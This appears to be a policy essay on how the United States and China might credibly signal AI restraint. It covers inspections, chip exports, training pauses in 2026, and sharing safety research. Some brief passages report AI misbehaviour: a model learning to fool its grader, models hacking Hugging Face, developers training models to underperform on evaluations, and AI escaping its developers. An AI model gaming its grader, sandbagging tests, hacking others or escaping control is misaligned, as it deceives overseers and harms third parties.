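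An expansionist that expected to gain far more than 5 from being trusted would let the inspectors in and try to fool them. The rival would then have to rely on what the inspectors found, not on the other side's willingness to let them in.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares their tools with what AI inspectors would need. Nuclear rules let other countries presume that a government has broken them if it refuses to cooperate, and Baker and colleagues think AI rules could work the same way. But a finished AI model would be harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can measure, because a developer can copy the model onto a few disks and run it elsewhere.

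Outside evaluators can test a model for dangerous abilities without learning everything about how the developer built it, so the developer risks fewer secrets than it would with full inspections. But the rival also learns less. The developer could withhold a more capable model, or train the one it submits to do badly on the tests. Even if it did neither, an American evaluator might not convince a Chinese official.

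### Loosening chip export controls

Selling chips to a rival would change the balance between the two countries more than idling the same chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures in which China has about 1.12 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips, or about one for every 17 in other countries.

| What the United States does with 1 million chips | Chips elsewhere for each chip in China |
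|---|---|
| Uses them | 17.0 |
| Idles them | 16.1 |
| Sells them to China | 8.5 |

These ratios treat all chips as equal and count every country except China on the American side, but they are still useful for comparing the two steps.

If the United States loosened its export controls to allow large sales of AI chips to China, China would know because it would receive the chips. An expansionist United States that wanted a commanding lead would refuse such large sales. But it might allow smaller ones to earn money or keep China dependent on American suppliers, so China would learn little about American intentions from a slight loosening. The United States could stop later sales, but it couldn't take back the chips it had delivered.

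The main loss for the United States would be some of its lead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that strong export controls and very good security around AI models could keep the United States ahead without needing to cooperate. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) argues that American and Chinese goals for the world order are fundamentally opposed and that China wants to change the existing order. If that means China would exploit American restraint, selling China more chips would strengthen an expansionist rival.

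Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could relax its chip export controls if it could verify how buyers used the chips. American companies would earn more, and the United States could still block military uses. The offer might reassure China less than an unconditional sale, though, because it would involve foreign checks on Chinese data centres.

### Writing respect for sovereignty into AI models

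A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how an AI system should behave. Patell and Guest suggest that American specifications could include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. American AI systems would then be more likely to refuse to help conquer another country.

An expansionist government would have little reason to object to publishing the rule in the model's specification, because it could keep a private version of the model without it. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests. A rival reading the specification can't see which version the American military uses. The government could also pay for research on making models follow their specifications, but developers want that research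 anyway, so funding it would be weak evidence of restraint.

The government could make the rule slower and more embarrassing to remove by requiring a public process for changing it, auditing any removal and limiting who could use an unrestricted model.

A much stricter version would guarantee that no American AI system could ever help dominate another country. It would have to cover ordinary science, because a discovery made for another purpose could lead to a weapon, and it would have to cover every later model that existing ones helped to build. Nobody knows how to do this, and a method for making an AI system's values permanent could also make bad values permanent. Special hardware might prevent chips from running systems with certain abilities, but Patell and Guest report that it could take several years to develop.

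### Limiting first strikes and secret weapons programmes

Patell and Guest also propose giving Congress more control over first strikes, by which they mean surprise attacks designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. American presidents sometimes use limited force without asking Congress. They report to Congress within 48 hours, and the law normally requires them to stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. An AI-enabled first strike might be over before Congress receives the first report.

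Some earlier reform proposals would not have covered a quick attack by autonomous weapons. A 2014 bill, for example, would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Autonomous weapons could finish an attack in much less time and without any soldiers. To reassure a rival, a new law would have to require consultation before any first strike, whatever weapons the United States used.

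Secret programmes would need separate rules. The Pentagon can limit reports on some of its most sensitive weapons to a few senior members of congressional committees and their staff. Patell and Guest suggest ending this exception for weapons developed with AI. They would also tighten the rules that let a president tell only eight congressional leaders about some covert operations, and sometimes delay telling them.

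A president who wanted to be free to launch a first strike would probably resist these laws, so supporting them would be some evidence of restraint. The laws would also bind later presidents, whereas a new president can replace cautious officials. But Congress could repeal the laws or approve a first strike.

The rival could read the laws but couldn't check whether officials obeyed them in secret programmes. The laws would slow the United States somewhat in a crisis and let more people know its secrets. The proposal could even alarm the rival, which might take it as a sign that the United States already had new AI weapons. A similar Chinese law would be less reassuring, since China's legislature does not act as an independent check on the Communist Party's leaders.

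### Domestic AI laws

A government's domestic policies can affect how much its rivals trust it. Between 1986 and 1988 Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile, loosened censorship and raised the number of exit visas for Soviet Jews from about 1,000 to 80,000. Some American officials saw these changes as evidence that he also wanted better relations abroad, even before he signed the INF Treaty.

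Political scientists who have extended Kydd's model to domestic policy argue that domestic reforms can reassure a rival when distrust is deep, because the results depend little on what the rival does. For example, NATO could have taken advantage of a Soviet tank withdrawal, but it could have done much less to exploit a Soviet decision to let more people emigrate.

The earlier calculation about trust also shows that a security-seeking state will go ahead with a reform, even if it is certain its rival will try to exploit it, when more than half of the state's payoff depends only on its own preferences. That share must exceed 90 per cent if the loss from being exploited is 9 instead of 1.

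A country's AI laws may depend partly on what its rival does. A law that requires safety tests protects the country's citizens whatever the rival does, but it could slow the country's companies while the rival's companies move ahead. Baker and colleagues write that American and Chinese lawmakers both appear to have backed away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind.

To reassure a rival, the law must also be one that an expansionist government would dislike. A government that planned to use AI against its rivals would still want its systems to work reliably, so it might accept many safety rules. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A law that also bound the army and the intelligence services would be better evidence of how a government meant to treat other countries.

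How a rival interprets the law depends partly on its own values. CSET warns that American promises about "democratic AI", which emphasise privacy and human rights, could cause a rift with partners that don't share those principles. China might take the same promises as criticism of its political system.

Laws are public, but a rival also has to judge whether they will last. In 2023 Owen Daniels of CSET wrote about the value of clear signals and President Biden's executive order on AI, in an article noted in *Costly signaling* (CSET, 2023). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but an act of Congress would have been harder to undo.

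### Two speculative devices

Patell and Guest also discuss two devices that would need major technical advances. An active shield is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Automatic degradation would lock or destroy some of a country's own assets, such as the power supply of its military data centres, if sensors detected that that country had launched a first strike.

Both devices would have to work out who had started a war, and both sides would have reason to deceive them. The United States might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and a rival might fake an American attack to shut down American data centres. Active shields would also have to make up much of the American arsenal. Otherwise, the United States could attack with its other weapons.

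A simpler device could disable a missile if it entered a rival's airspace. The device would only have to track the missile's location, which is easier than determining who attacked first. But the United States couldn't use that missile to retaliate against the rival either, so it would lose some of its ability to deter an attack.

### How the steps compare

Patell and Guest think several steps together might reassure a rival even if each is too weak alone. In the table, the United States is the sender.

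| Step | What it would show | Would an expansionist refuse? | Can the rival check it? | What the sender loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle or cap large clusters | Willingness to delay its own progress | More likely if frontier training stops | A shutdown at a known site, but not hidden work | About $2–4 billion per gigawatt for three months, and some of its lead |
| Keep chips in a third country | Willingness to risk losing them | Yes, if they are a large enough share | The chips abroad, but not all those at home | Control of the chips, and perhaps secrets |
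| Admit inspectors | Whether known sites follow the rules | Often, if the inspections work well | Partly now, better with new technology | Secrecy, and the cost of monitoring |
| Admit outside evaluators | What the tested models can do | Probably not | Only for the models they receive | Some secrecy |
| Loosen chip export controls | Willingness to accept a stronger rival | Large sales, but perhaps not small ones | Yes | Some of its lead |
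| Put sovereignty in model specifications | A stated intention | No | The text, but not the models in secret use | Very little |
| Limit first strikes and secret programmes | Willingness to accept oversight | Probably, if the law has few exceptions | The law, but not secret compliance | Speed and secrecy |
| Pass binding AI laws | Domestic priorities, and perhaps foreign ones | Only if the law limits military or intelligence use | The law and some enforcement | Compliance costs, and perhaps speed |
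| Active shields or automatic degradation (speculative) | That a first strike would fail or be punished | Yes, if the device works | Not with current technology | Military freedom, and safety if the device fails |

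## Can a step be both safe to reverse and worth believing?

A government that switches off a data centre can switch it back on if its rival takes advantage. That makes the step safer for a security-seeking state, but an expansionist state can switch one off just as safely and restart it when it chooses. If the government instead published the weights of its best model, the rival would find the step harder to dismiss, because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. But if the rival were expansionist, the government would have strengthened it permanently.

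### How reversal changes the size of a convincing step

In Kydd's game, a state that holds back while its rival arms bears the loss for the whole first round. Suppose instead that it can notice the cheating and end its restraint partway through. If it stops halfway, it suffers half the loss and the rival gets half the usual gain. Nobody can reverse the second round. The table shows which steps would then separate the two types when trust is 25 per cent. Each step's size is measured relative to what follows it.

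| Share of the round before the victim reacts | Smallest step an expansionist won't fake | Largest step a security-seeking state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no reversal) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.73 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 50% | 1.33 | No limit |
| 30% | 4.00 | No limit |
| 20% or less | No step is large enough | No limit |

Reversibility makes small steps less informative, but it also lets a security-seeking state risk much larger ones. If the victim of a betrayal can react halfway through, a step worth 1.5 times what follows will show which states are peaceful. Even a peaceful state would refuse that step if it couldn't be reversed.

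The advantage disappears when reactions are very fast. An expansionist gains little from a betrayal that its victim ends almost at once, so it does better to keep up mutual restraint and wait for the second round.

The calculation also assumes that the state can see what its rival is doing. If the rival cheats in a hidden laboratory, the state will keep up its restraint for the whole round and be as exposed as if it could not reverse the step.

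### Reversibility, cost and visibility

Whoever takes a reversible step can still lose something they can't get back. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was learning to fool the process that graded it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company went back to an earlier saved version of the model and lost the time and computing it had spent on three days of training. Likewise, a government that pauses a training run can restart it at any point but may still be weeks behind.

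Some irreversible steps sacrifice very little. A developer that publishes the weights of an outdated model can never take them back, but it may have given away nothing its rivals wanted. The permanence matters more with a new model. In 2025 OpenAI twice delayed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that the company wanted more safety tests before releasing weights it could not retract.

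A step's visibility is separate from its permanence and expense. A rival can download published weights and examine them. But if a company deletes its best model, the rival can't tell whether it kept a copy, although a genuine deletion would be permanent and expensive. A pause is partly visible, since a rival can see an idle site but not hidden work.

### How quickly companies lifted their pauses in 2026

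OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. They did so for safety, not to signal to China on behalf of the American government, but the stoppages are still useful evidence of how fast a developer can restart and how much outsiders find out.

| Company | What stopped | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the tasks it uses for training | After about a month |
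| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, on its latest models | Smaller work after two weeks, the largest run on 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Cyber tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training tasks | The tests and most training by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 1 October, after 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, for its next model | Planned for January |

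OpenAI's summer pause followed its models' hack of the AI company Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, OpenAI said that its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted the run ten days later under new security rules, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

The pause was also partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. However, some of the extra computing the company took on outlasted the pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

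Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the longest delay, six weeks, on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 23 per cent of a 6-month lead and 12 per cent of a 12-month one. OpenAI's 11 days in September would be 6 and 3 per cent. The real losses were probably smaller, since work continued around the pauses. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller experiments would make up for part of Anthropic's delay.

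A Chinese official would have had little reason to find Anthropic's delay reassuring. One of the delay's main purposes was to protect the model's weights from theft, and that protection would make the model harder for China to copy. Amodei also wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). An expansionist American government could have welcomed both the delay and the reasons for it.

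Outsiders also learned about most of these pauses late, or had to take the company's word for them. In mid-August, Anthropic insisted that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it disclosed that it had paused some training and tests after its own incidents. Anyone comparing the two companies' public statements earlier that month would have been misled.

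*Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post on techtrenches.dev, makes a similar complaint about the November delay: nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins. The post still accepts that the date moved, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk.

### When to enlarge a step and when to stop

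Suppose the United States and China each think there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is security-seeking. The United States pauses frontier training at a one-gigawatt site for three months, losing about $4 billion by the earlier estimate. China has far fewer chips, so it responds with a smaller pause that matters as much to it. Real signals are imperfect, so assume that a security-seeking government is only twice as likely as an expansionist one to take each step. Each government's estimate that the other is security-seeking then rises to 33 per cent after one exchange, 50 per cent after two and 67 per cent after three.

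The last column of the table applies Kydd's lower limit to each pair of steps. If the next step is larger than the value shown there, an expansionist will go along with the present step and wait to cheat.

| Trust beforehand | American step | Gigawatt-months idle | Largest next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | One site for three months | 3 | 7.5 |
| 33% | Two sites for three months | 6 | 9 |
| 50% | Two sites for four months | 8 | 8 |
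| 67% | Two sites for three months | 6 | 4.5 |

The steps can grow quickly only while trust is low. Once trust reaches one half, the next step can be no larger than the last, which conflicts with Osgood's advice to enlarge the steps whenever the rival responds. An expansionist gains more by waiting as it becomes more likely to meet a trusting rival. The true limits are tighter, because an expansionist that looks several steps ahead also counts what it could gain later.

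At 50 per cent trust, the United States could stop taking unilateral steps and negotiate an agreement with inspections. If being cheated were much more harmful, it would need 90 per cent trust. Reaching that level would take at least six successful exchanges, and governments might not have time for so many.

Hidden work would undermine the sequence early. If American researchers recovered half the work lost in the first stop by working elsewhere, the stop would be worth only 1.5 gigawatt-months. The second step would then be four times as large as the first, above the limit of two and a half times at 20 per cent trust. An expansionist United States would willingly take the first step, and if China suspected this, it would learn little from that step.

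China might also do nothing. Suppose a security-seeking China would respond eight times in ten and an expansionist one four times in ten. One failure to respond should lower American trust from 20 to 8 per cent, and a second to below 3 per cent. By then the United States would have lost a little over $8 billion and would have good reason to resume full training.

But if a security-seeking China would miss or misread half of such steps, and an expansionist China would answer only a quarter of them, the first silence should lower American trust only to 14 per cent. It would therefore be worth asking Chinese officials what they saw before treating silence as a refusal. The United States should also decide in advance how many attempts to make, since a government that has already lost billions may be tempted to try once more.

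Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes a much larger first step. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

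The first table favours very large steps that can be reversed, and Lifland includes a condition for ending this one. But the condition is vague. China could prolong the talks while catching up, and American officials would disagree about when its leaders had shown they were determined to race. A fixed date for reviewing Chinese conduct would help, but only if the United States could see enough of China's AI work to judge it.

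### Making reversal harder for an expansionist

As a compromise, a government could stop training at certain sites for three months at a time, with each pause renewing automatically unless the government gave public notice. The notice would warn the rival before work restarted, but the government would remain exposed until the notice period ended.

The first table can help set the length of the notice period. Suppose the first round lasts a year, cheating takes two months to detect, and trust is at 25 per cent. With two months' notice, a victim would react four months in, a third of the way through the round, and the step would have to be worth three times everything that followed. With four months' notice, the victim would react halfway through, and 1.33 times would be enough. A longer notice period makes smaller steps convincing, but it also gives a cheating rival more time to get ahead.

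A deposit comes closer to removing the conflict, because the state gets it back only if it behaves well. A security-seeking state loses only the use of the deposit for a while, whereas an expansionist state must give up either the deposit or its plans. Keeping chips abroad works this way. For other deposits, Patell and Guest suggest a return date set some time after the United States reaches an agreed level of AI development. That would give its rival a period of relative safety to negotiate new arrangements or catch up. They also suggest increasing the deposit as AI grows the economy.

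A state can also choose steps that expose it only to the rival it wants to reassure. If the United States published the weights of a powerful model, it would strengthen criminals and other governments as well as China. The added danger from those others would hurt the United States whether or not it wanted to cooperate with China, so accepting it would reveal little about American intentions toward China. Letting Chinese inspectors into a data centre would be a narrower risk.

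Companies that pause alone face a similar problem, because domestic competitors can overtake them. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims, and calls for a verified pause by leading laboratories in several countries. A government could partly solve this by ordering all the laboratories in its country to pause together, so that they would lose ground only to foreign developers.

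Announcing a step publicly is the easiest way to make it harder to reverse, but the record of 2026 suggests that publicity is a weak constraint. Anthropic had publicly committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that the company withdrew this commitment in February. In November, Anthropic completed the largest initial share sale on record. A president might suffer more for breaking a promise to voters, but only if the voters cared about it.

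A rival would also have to find out about a restart. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If a state did the same after a public pause, its rival could lose three weeks of warning. Outside monitors allowed to report a restart on the day it happened would close that gap, if the rival trusted them. METR and Redwood Research, which had examined OpenAI's internal safeguards, did not have that role. They reported on 22 October that they had not even verified the company's fixes for the flaws they had found.

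## Does sharing AI safety research reassure a rival?

A government that pauses training loses time, but one that shares a method for controlling AI systems with its rival may lose almost nothing. It may also become safer itself, because an AI system that escaped its developers in China could harm Americans too. This makes sharing easy to offer, but it also makes the government's motives hard to judge. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when it told the Soviet Union how to lock nuclear weapons.

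### Locks for the other side's weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described such safeguards at an arms control conference in Michigan.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses nuclear weapon locks as an example of a leader sharing technology out of self-interest. The United States and the Soviet Union both gained if no Soviet officer could start a war without orders. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how American warheads worked.

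An expansionist United States would have had the same reason to share, since a stray Soviet missile would have killed just as many Americans. It might also have hoped to prevent Soviet retaliation, because officers could not have fired locked weapons if a surprise attack had killed the leaders who held the codes. A suspicious Soviet planner could therefore have seen the advice as a trap. The disclosure was sensible, but by Kydd's standard it was weak evidence of peaceful intent.

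The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, though it is hard to tell how much American advice contributed. The effect on Soviet opinion is even harder to isolate, because the disclosure came between the Cuban missile crisis and Kennedy's 1963 speech.

### Why some transfers worked

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied the locks and later cases in a 2024 article, *Keep your enemies safer*. He argues that complex technology is much harder to share. An official can explain a simple lock in a speech, but a complicated system depends on know-how that experts pass on by working together. They have to do this without giving away weapon secrets, which is much easier if they have known each other for years.

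By the 1990s the locks were part of the design of American warheads. When China asked for help with its own locks, the Clinton administration refused because explaining the technology might have revealed too much. After the September 11 attacks, American officials considered offering the locks to Pakistan, but some Pakistanis feared they would contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. The United States instead gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding the weapons.

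Cooperation with Russia went further. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. Weapons scientists from the two countries also met through it, and after the Soviet Union collapsed, their laboratories worked together to protect plutonium and enriched uranium from theft.

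The Chinese case is less encouraging. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Hecker, a former director of the U.S. weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, recalls that after the political opening of the early 1970s China was eager to learn and the United States was eager to resume scientific ties. Contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs.

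Some work resumed later. The two governments agreed in 2011 to set up a nuclear security centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020 on problems such as nuclear terrorism. But NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that rivalry has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. In July 2026, NTI helped bring experts from both countries together at the centre again.

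Decades of useful work on nuclear safety did not stop the two governments from distrusting each other. The timing suggests that political relations affected how much safety work was possible more than the work affected relations. Relations might still have been worse without it.

### Which research is risky to share

Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers in sharing AI safety research with a rival. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It might help the rival catch up. It might expose other national secrets, such as weak points in the power grid. The rival might also use its access to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in software that both sides use. They then rate four areas of research.

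| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

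Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are the best candidates for sharing because they mostly record what both sides already know. Even protocols can favour one country. States and companies have sometimes pushed through international technical standards that suited their own industries.

Verification research looks for ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. It adds little to what AI can do, and the two sides can agree in advance what a check may reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, allowed surveillance flights to carry only certified sensors of a set resolution. But designing a check for AI chips may require detailed knowledge of them, and a dishonest partner could build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders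 who find flaws.

Evaluations test what a model can do. To find out whether a model could help a hacker, testers have to elicit its best performance, and the same techniques may make the model more useful. Researchers found, for instance, that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives a developer who wants that ability a way to measure progress. Tests for bias or false statements are much less risky to share.

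Shared infrastructure ranges from testing software to a jointly owned computing cluster. A partner could use such a cluster to build something harmful, but the others would be more likely to notice than if it used its own computers.

Bucknall and colleagues give no rating for interpretability, research into how a model arrives at its outputs, but their four questions suggest a mixed answer. Scientists could do much of the work on models whose weights are already public, so neither side would have to show the other its best system. But a tool that shows why a model makes mistakes can also help its developer build a better model.

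Sharing methods for training a model to behave well can also help a rival commercially. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This method made models less likely to produce harmful answers, but it also made them better at following instructions, which helped turn them into popular products. A country that had shared the method only for safety would also have strengthened its rival's AI industry.

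### The safest gifts reveal the least

Those ratings measure the danger to the side sharing the research, but not what the rival would learn about that side's aims. Research that is safe to share tends to be poor evidence of peaceful intent. Suppose, for example, that a method would make a Chinese AI accident less likely, which is worth 5 to the United States, but would also improve China's AI. An expansionist United States, which wants a commanding lead, would mind that improvement three times as much as a security-seeking one.

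| How much the method improves China's AI | Loss to a security-seeking US | Loss to an expansionist US | Who shares it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 1 | 3 | Both |
| Considerably | 3 | 9 | Only the security-seeking US |
| A great deal | 6 | 18 | Neither |

Sharing gives China evidence of the sharer's intentions only in the middle row, where the method carries the kind of risk that Bucknall and colleagues would advise limiting. Even there, an expansionist would also share if it expected to gain more than 4 from looking peaceful. Protocols belong in the top row, so sharing them gives China no such evidence.

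The talks themselves also bring benefits that an expansionist would want. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quotes former American officials who argue that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for American sceptics, but a Chinese official who reads it has less reason to see the talks as a sign of goodwill.

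Research on verification is a partial exception. A government that plans to cheat would prefer that nobody could check, so serious work on better checks is more reassuring than its low risk would suggest. But a government can join the research without agreeing to inspections of its own data centres, and one that plans to cheat might join to learn where the checks are weak. A government would give stronger evidence if it later let its rival use the tools to inspect its data centres.

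Research that scientists publish openly is even weaker evidence of a government's aims. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. China could use it, but so could everyone else, and the American government had not decided to share it.

### The case for sharing anyway

Sharing safety research can be worthwhile even if it doesn't build trust. If a safety method prevents a Chinese accident that would have spread abroad, the United States benefits whatever China thinks of American motives. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the nuclear locks that a country may have to make its competitors safer to stay safe itself.

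Refusing to share can also reveal more than sharing does. Suppose 95 of 100 security-seeking governments would share a harmless safety method, and so would 80 of 100 expansionist ones. If a rival is initially 40 per cent confident that a government is security-seeking, sharing raises that confidence only to about 44 per cent, while refusing cuts it to about 14 per cent. As with inspections, a refusal is much weaker evidence of expansionist aims when sharing could expose military secrets.

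Defenders of sharing can add that a government that helps its rival avoid failure must not want the rival to fail. This argument is most convincing when the failure would harm only the rival. Even an expansionist United States would want to prevent a Chinese AI system from spreading across the internet, but it might welcome a flaw that ruined a costly Chinese training run. Helping China fix such a flaw would therefore be better evidence of goodwill, but it would also help China catch up, so American officials would find it much harder to approve.

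Working contacts may matter more in the long run. RAND notes that past contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, as it did in the nuclear case. AI researchers already have many such ties. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese researchers overtook British ones in 2017 as Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019.

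RAND's advice contains some tension, because it also suggests that the United States would be safer discussing risk management and incident reporting than technical topics. Those talks would help officials and policy experts get to know each other, but they might do less for the engineers who would one day have to build and trust a monitoring device together. Verification research looks like a reasonable exception to avoiding technical topics, given the low risks that Bucknall and colleagues find in it.

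Better safety methods could also speed up the race. Fear of losing control of an AI system is one of the few reasons for both countries to hold back, and a method that made such systems seem manageable would weaken that fear. A developer could use the method to release a system it had thought too unreliable. A country would face the same temptation even if it never shared the method, so this is a reason to be careful about which methods to develop at all.

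### What each side was willing to share in 2026

American officials offered to share practices with China but not the technology. In May the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China would work out best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that he also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead. Semafor reported that American sceptics expected a dialogue to backfire, and that the disagreement did not follow party lines.

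Bessent gave a longer list on 10 November, before a summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected a channel for reporting serious incidents and an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command of them. But six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in other countries. After the summit, Bessent said American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

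An expansionist United States could have made the same offer to share safety research, since it would keep its chips and its lead in AI. A security-seeking United States that distrusted China could have made it too, so the offer gives Chinese officials little reason to change their view of American intentions in either direction.

Chinese leaders spoke in more general terms. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays the state news agency's account that Xi Jinping told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Scholars at Tsinghua have been more specific, though they don't speak for the government. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026) proposes joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing, better communication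 about major incidents, and shared ways of sorting AI risks by severity.

In the same collection, Sun Chenghao writes that nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much openness in the near term. On military AI, Sun would build on agreed principles before attempting technical cooperation. Sun also wants the two countries to promote open-source technology and share basic algorithms with poorer countries. Bessent's offers included nothing like this last proposal, and an American official worried about the American lead would probably see it as a request for technology.

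Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, writes that Western governments often expect rules and openness to build trust gradually, whereas China tends to see trust as a precondition for cooperating on sensitive technology. Each side also asks first whether a proposal would help the other. And many in China believe that American talk of security hides an effort to hold their country back, much as some Pakistanis were suspicious of the American locks. If so, they could distrust a safety method because it came from the United States, even if it worked well.

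Xiao suggests that the two countries could try to avoid miscalculation by exchanging information about AI accidents, basic safety principles and ways that people misuse models, without expecting to trust each other afterwards. This proposal fits the nuclear record better than the hope that shared safety work will change what rivals think of each other.

Testing appears on both the American and the Tsinghua lists, but it covers very different exchanges. Agreeing on when a developer should test a model is close to writing a protocol, while sharing the techniques that bring out a model's hacking ability would be far more sensitive. Neither list includes research into verification, although Western and Chinese scientists recommended it at a meeting in Venice in 2024. A rival would need that research to check compliance with most caps on AI training.

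## Can the leader or the laggard better afford restraint?

The United States leads China in AI, so it could stop work for a few weeks and still be ahead. China fears that lead, and would learn a lot about American intentions if the United States gave up part of it. But if China turned out to be expansionist, the United States would have weakened the advantage that protects it. China has no lead to lose, so a pause would hurt it less, but an American official might conclude that China had paused only because it was short of chips.

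### How large is the American lead?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines models' results on many tests into one score. Since 2023 every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI measures the American lead from the dates when companies release their models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a newsletter article, adds about two months to that lead because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. It also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not learn from American work.

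In May 2026, Epoch AI reported a four-month gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but the comparison does not separate models by country and covers only the period since January 2026.

NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that China has kept narrowing the gap despite export controls. Some of the disagreement about the length of the gap comes from how it is measured. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models only every few weeks or months, and two models rarely get exactly the same score. A Chinese model's score will usually fall between those of two American models, and the gap looks longer if one counts from the weaker of the two.

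### What a three-month halt would cost

The top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, if American companies stopped improving their models for three months while Chinese companies continued as before, the United States would forgo a gain of about 3.5 points.

| Estimate of the American lead | Months | Share lost in a three-month halt |
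|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap since 2023 | 4 | 75% |
| Average gap since 2023 | 7 | 43% |
| Average gap plus ChinaTalk's two months | 9 | 33% |
| Gap if China could not learn from American work | 13–14 | 21–23% |

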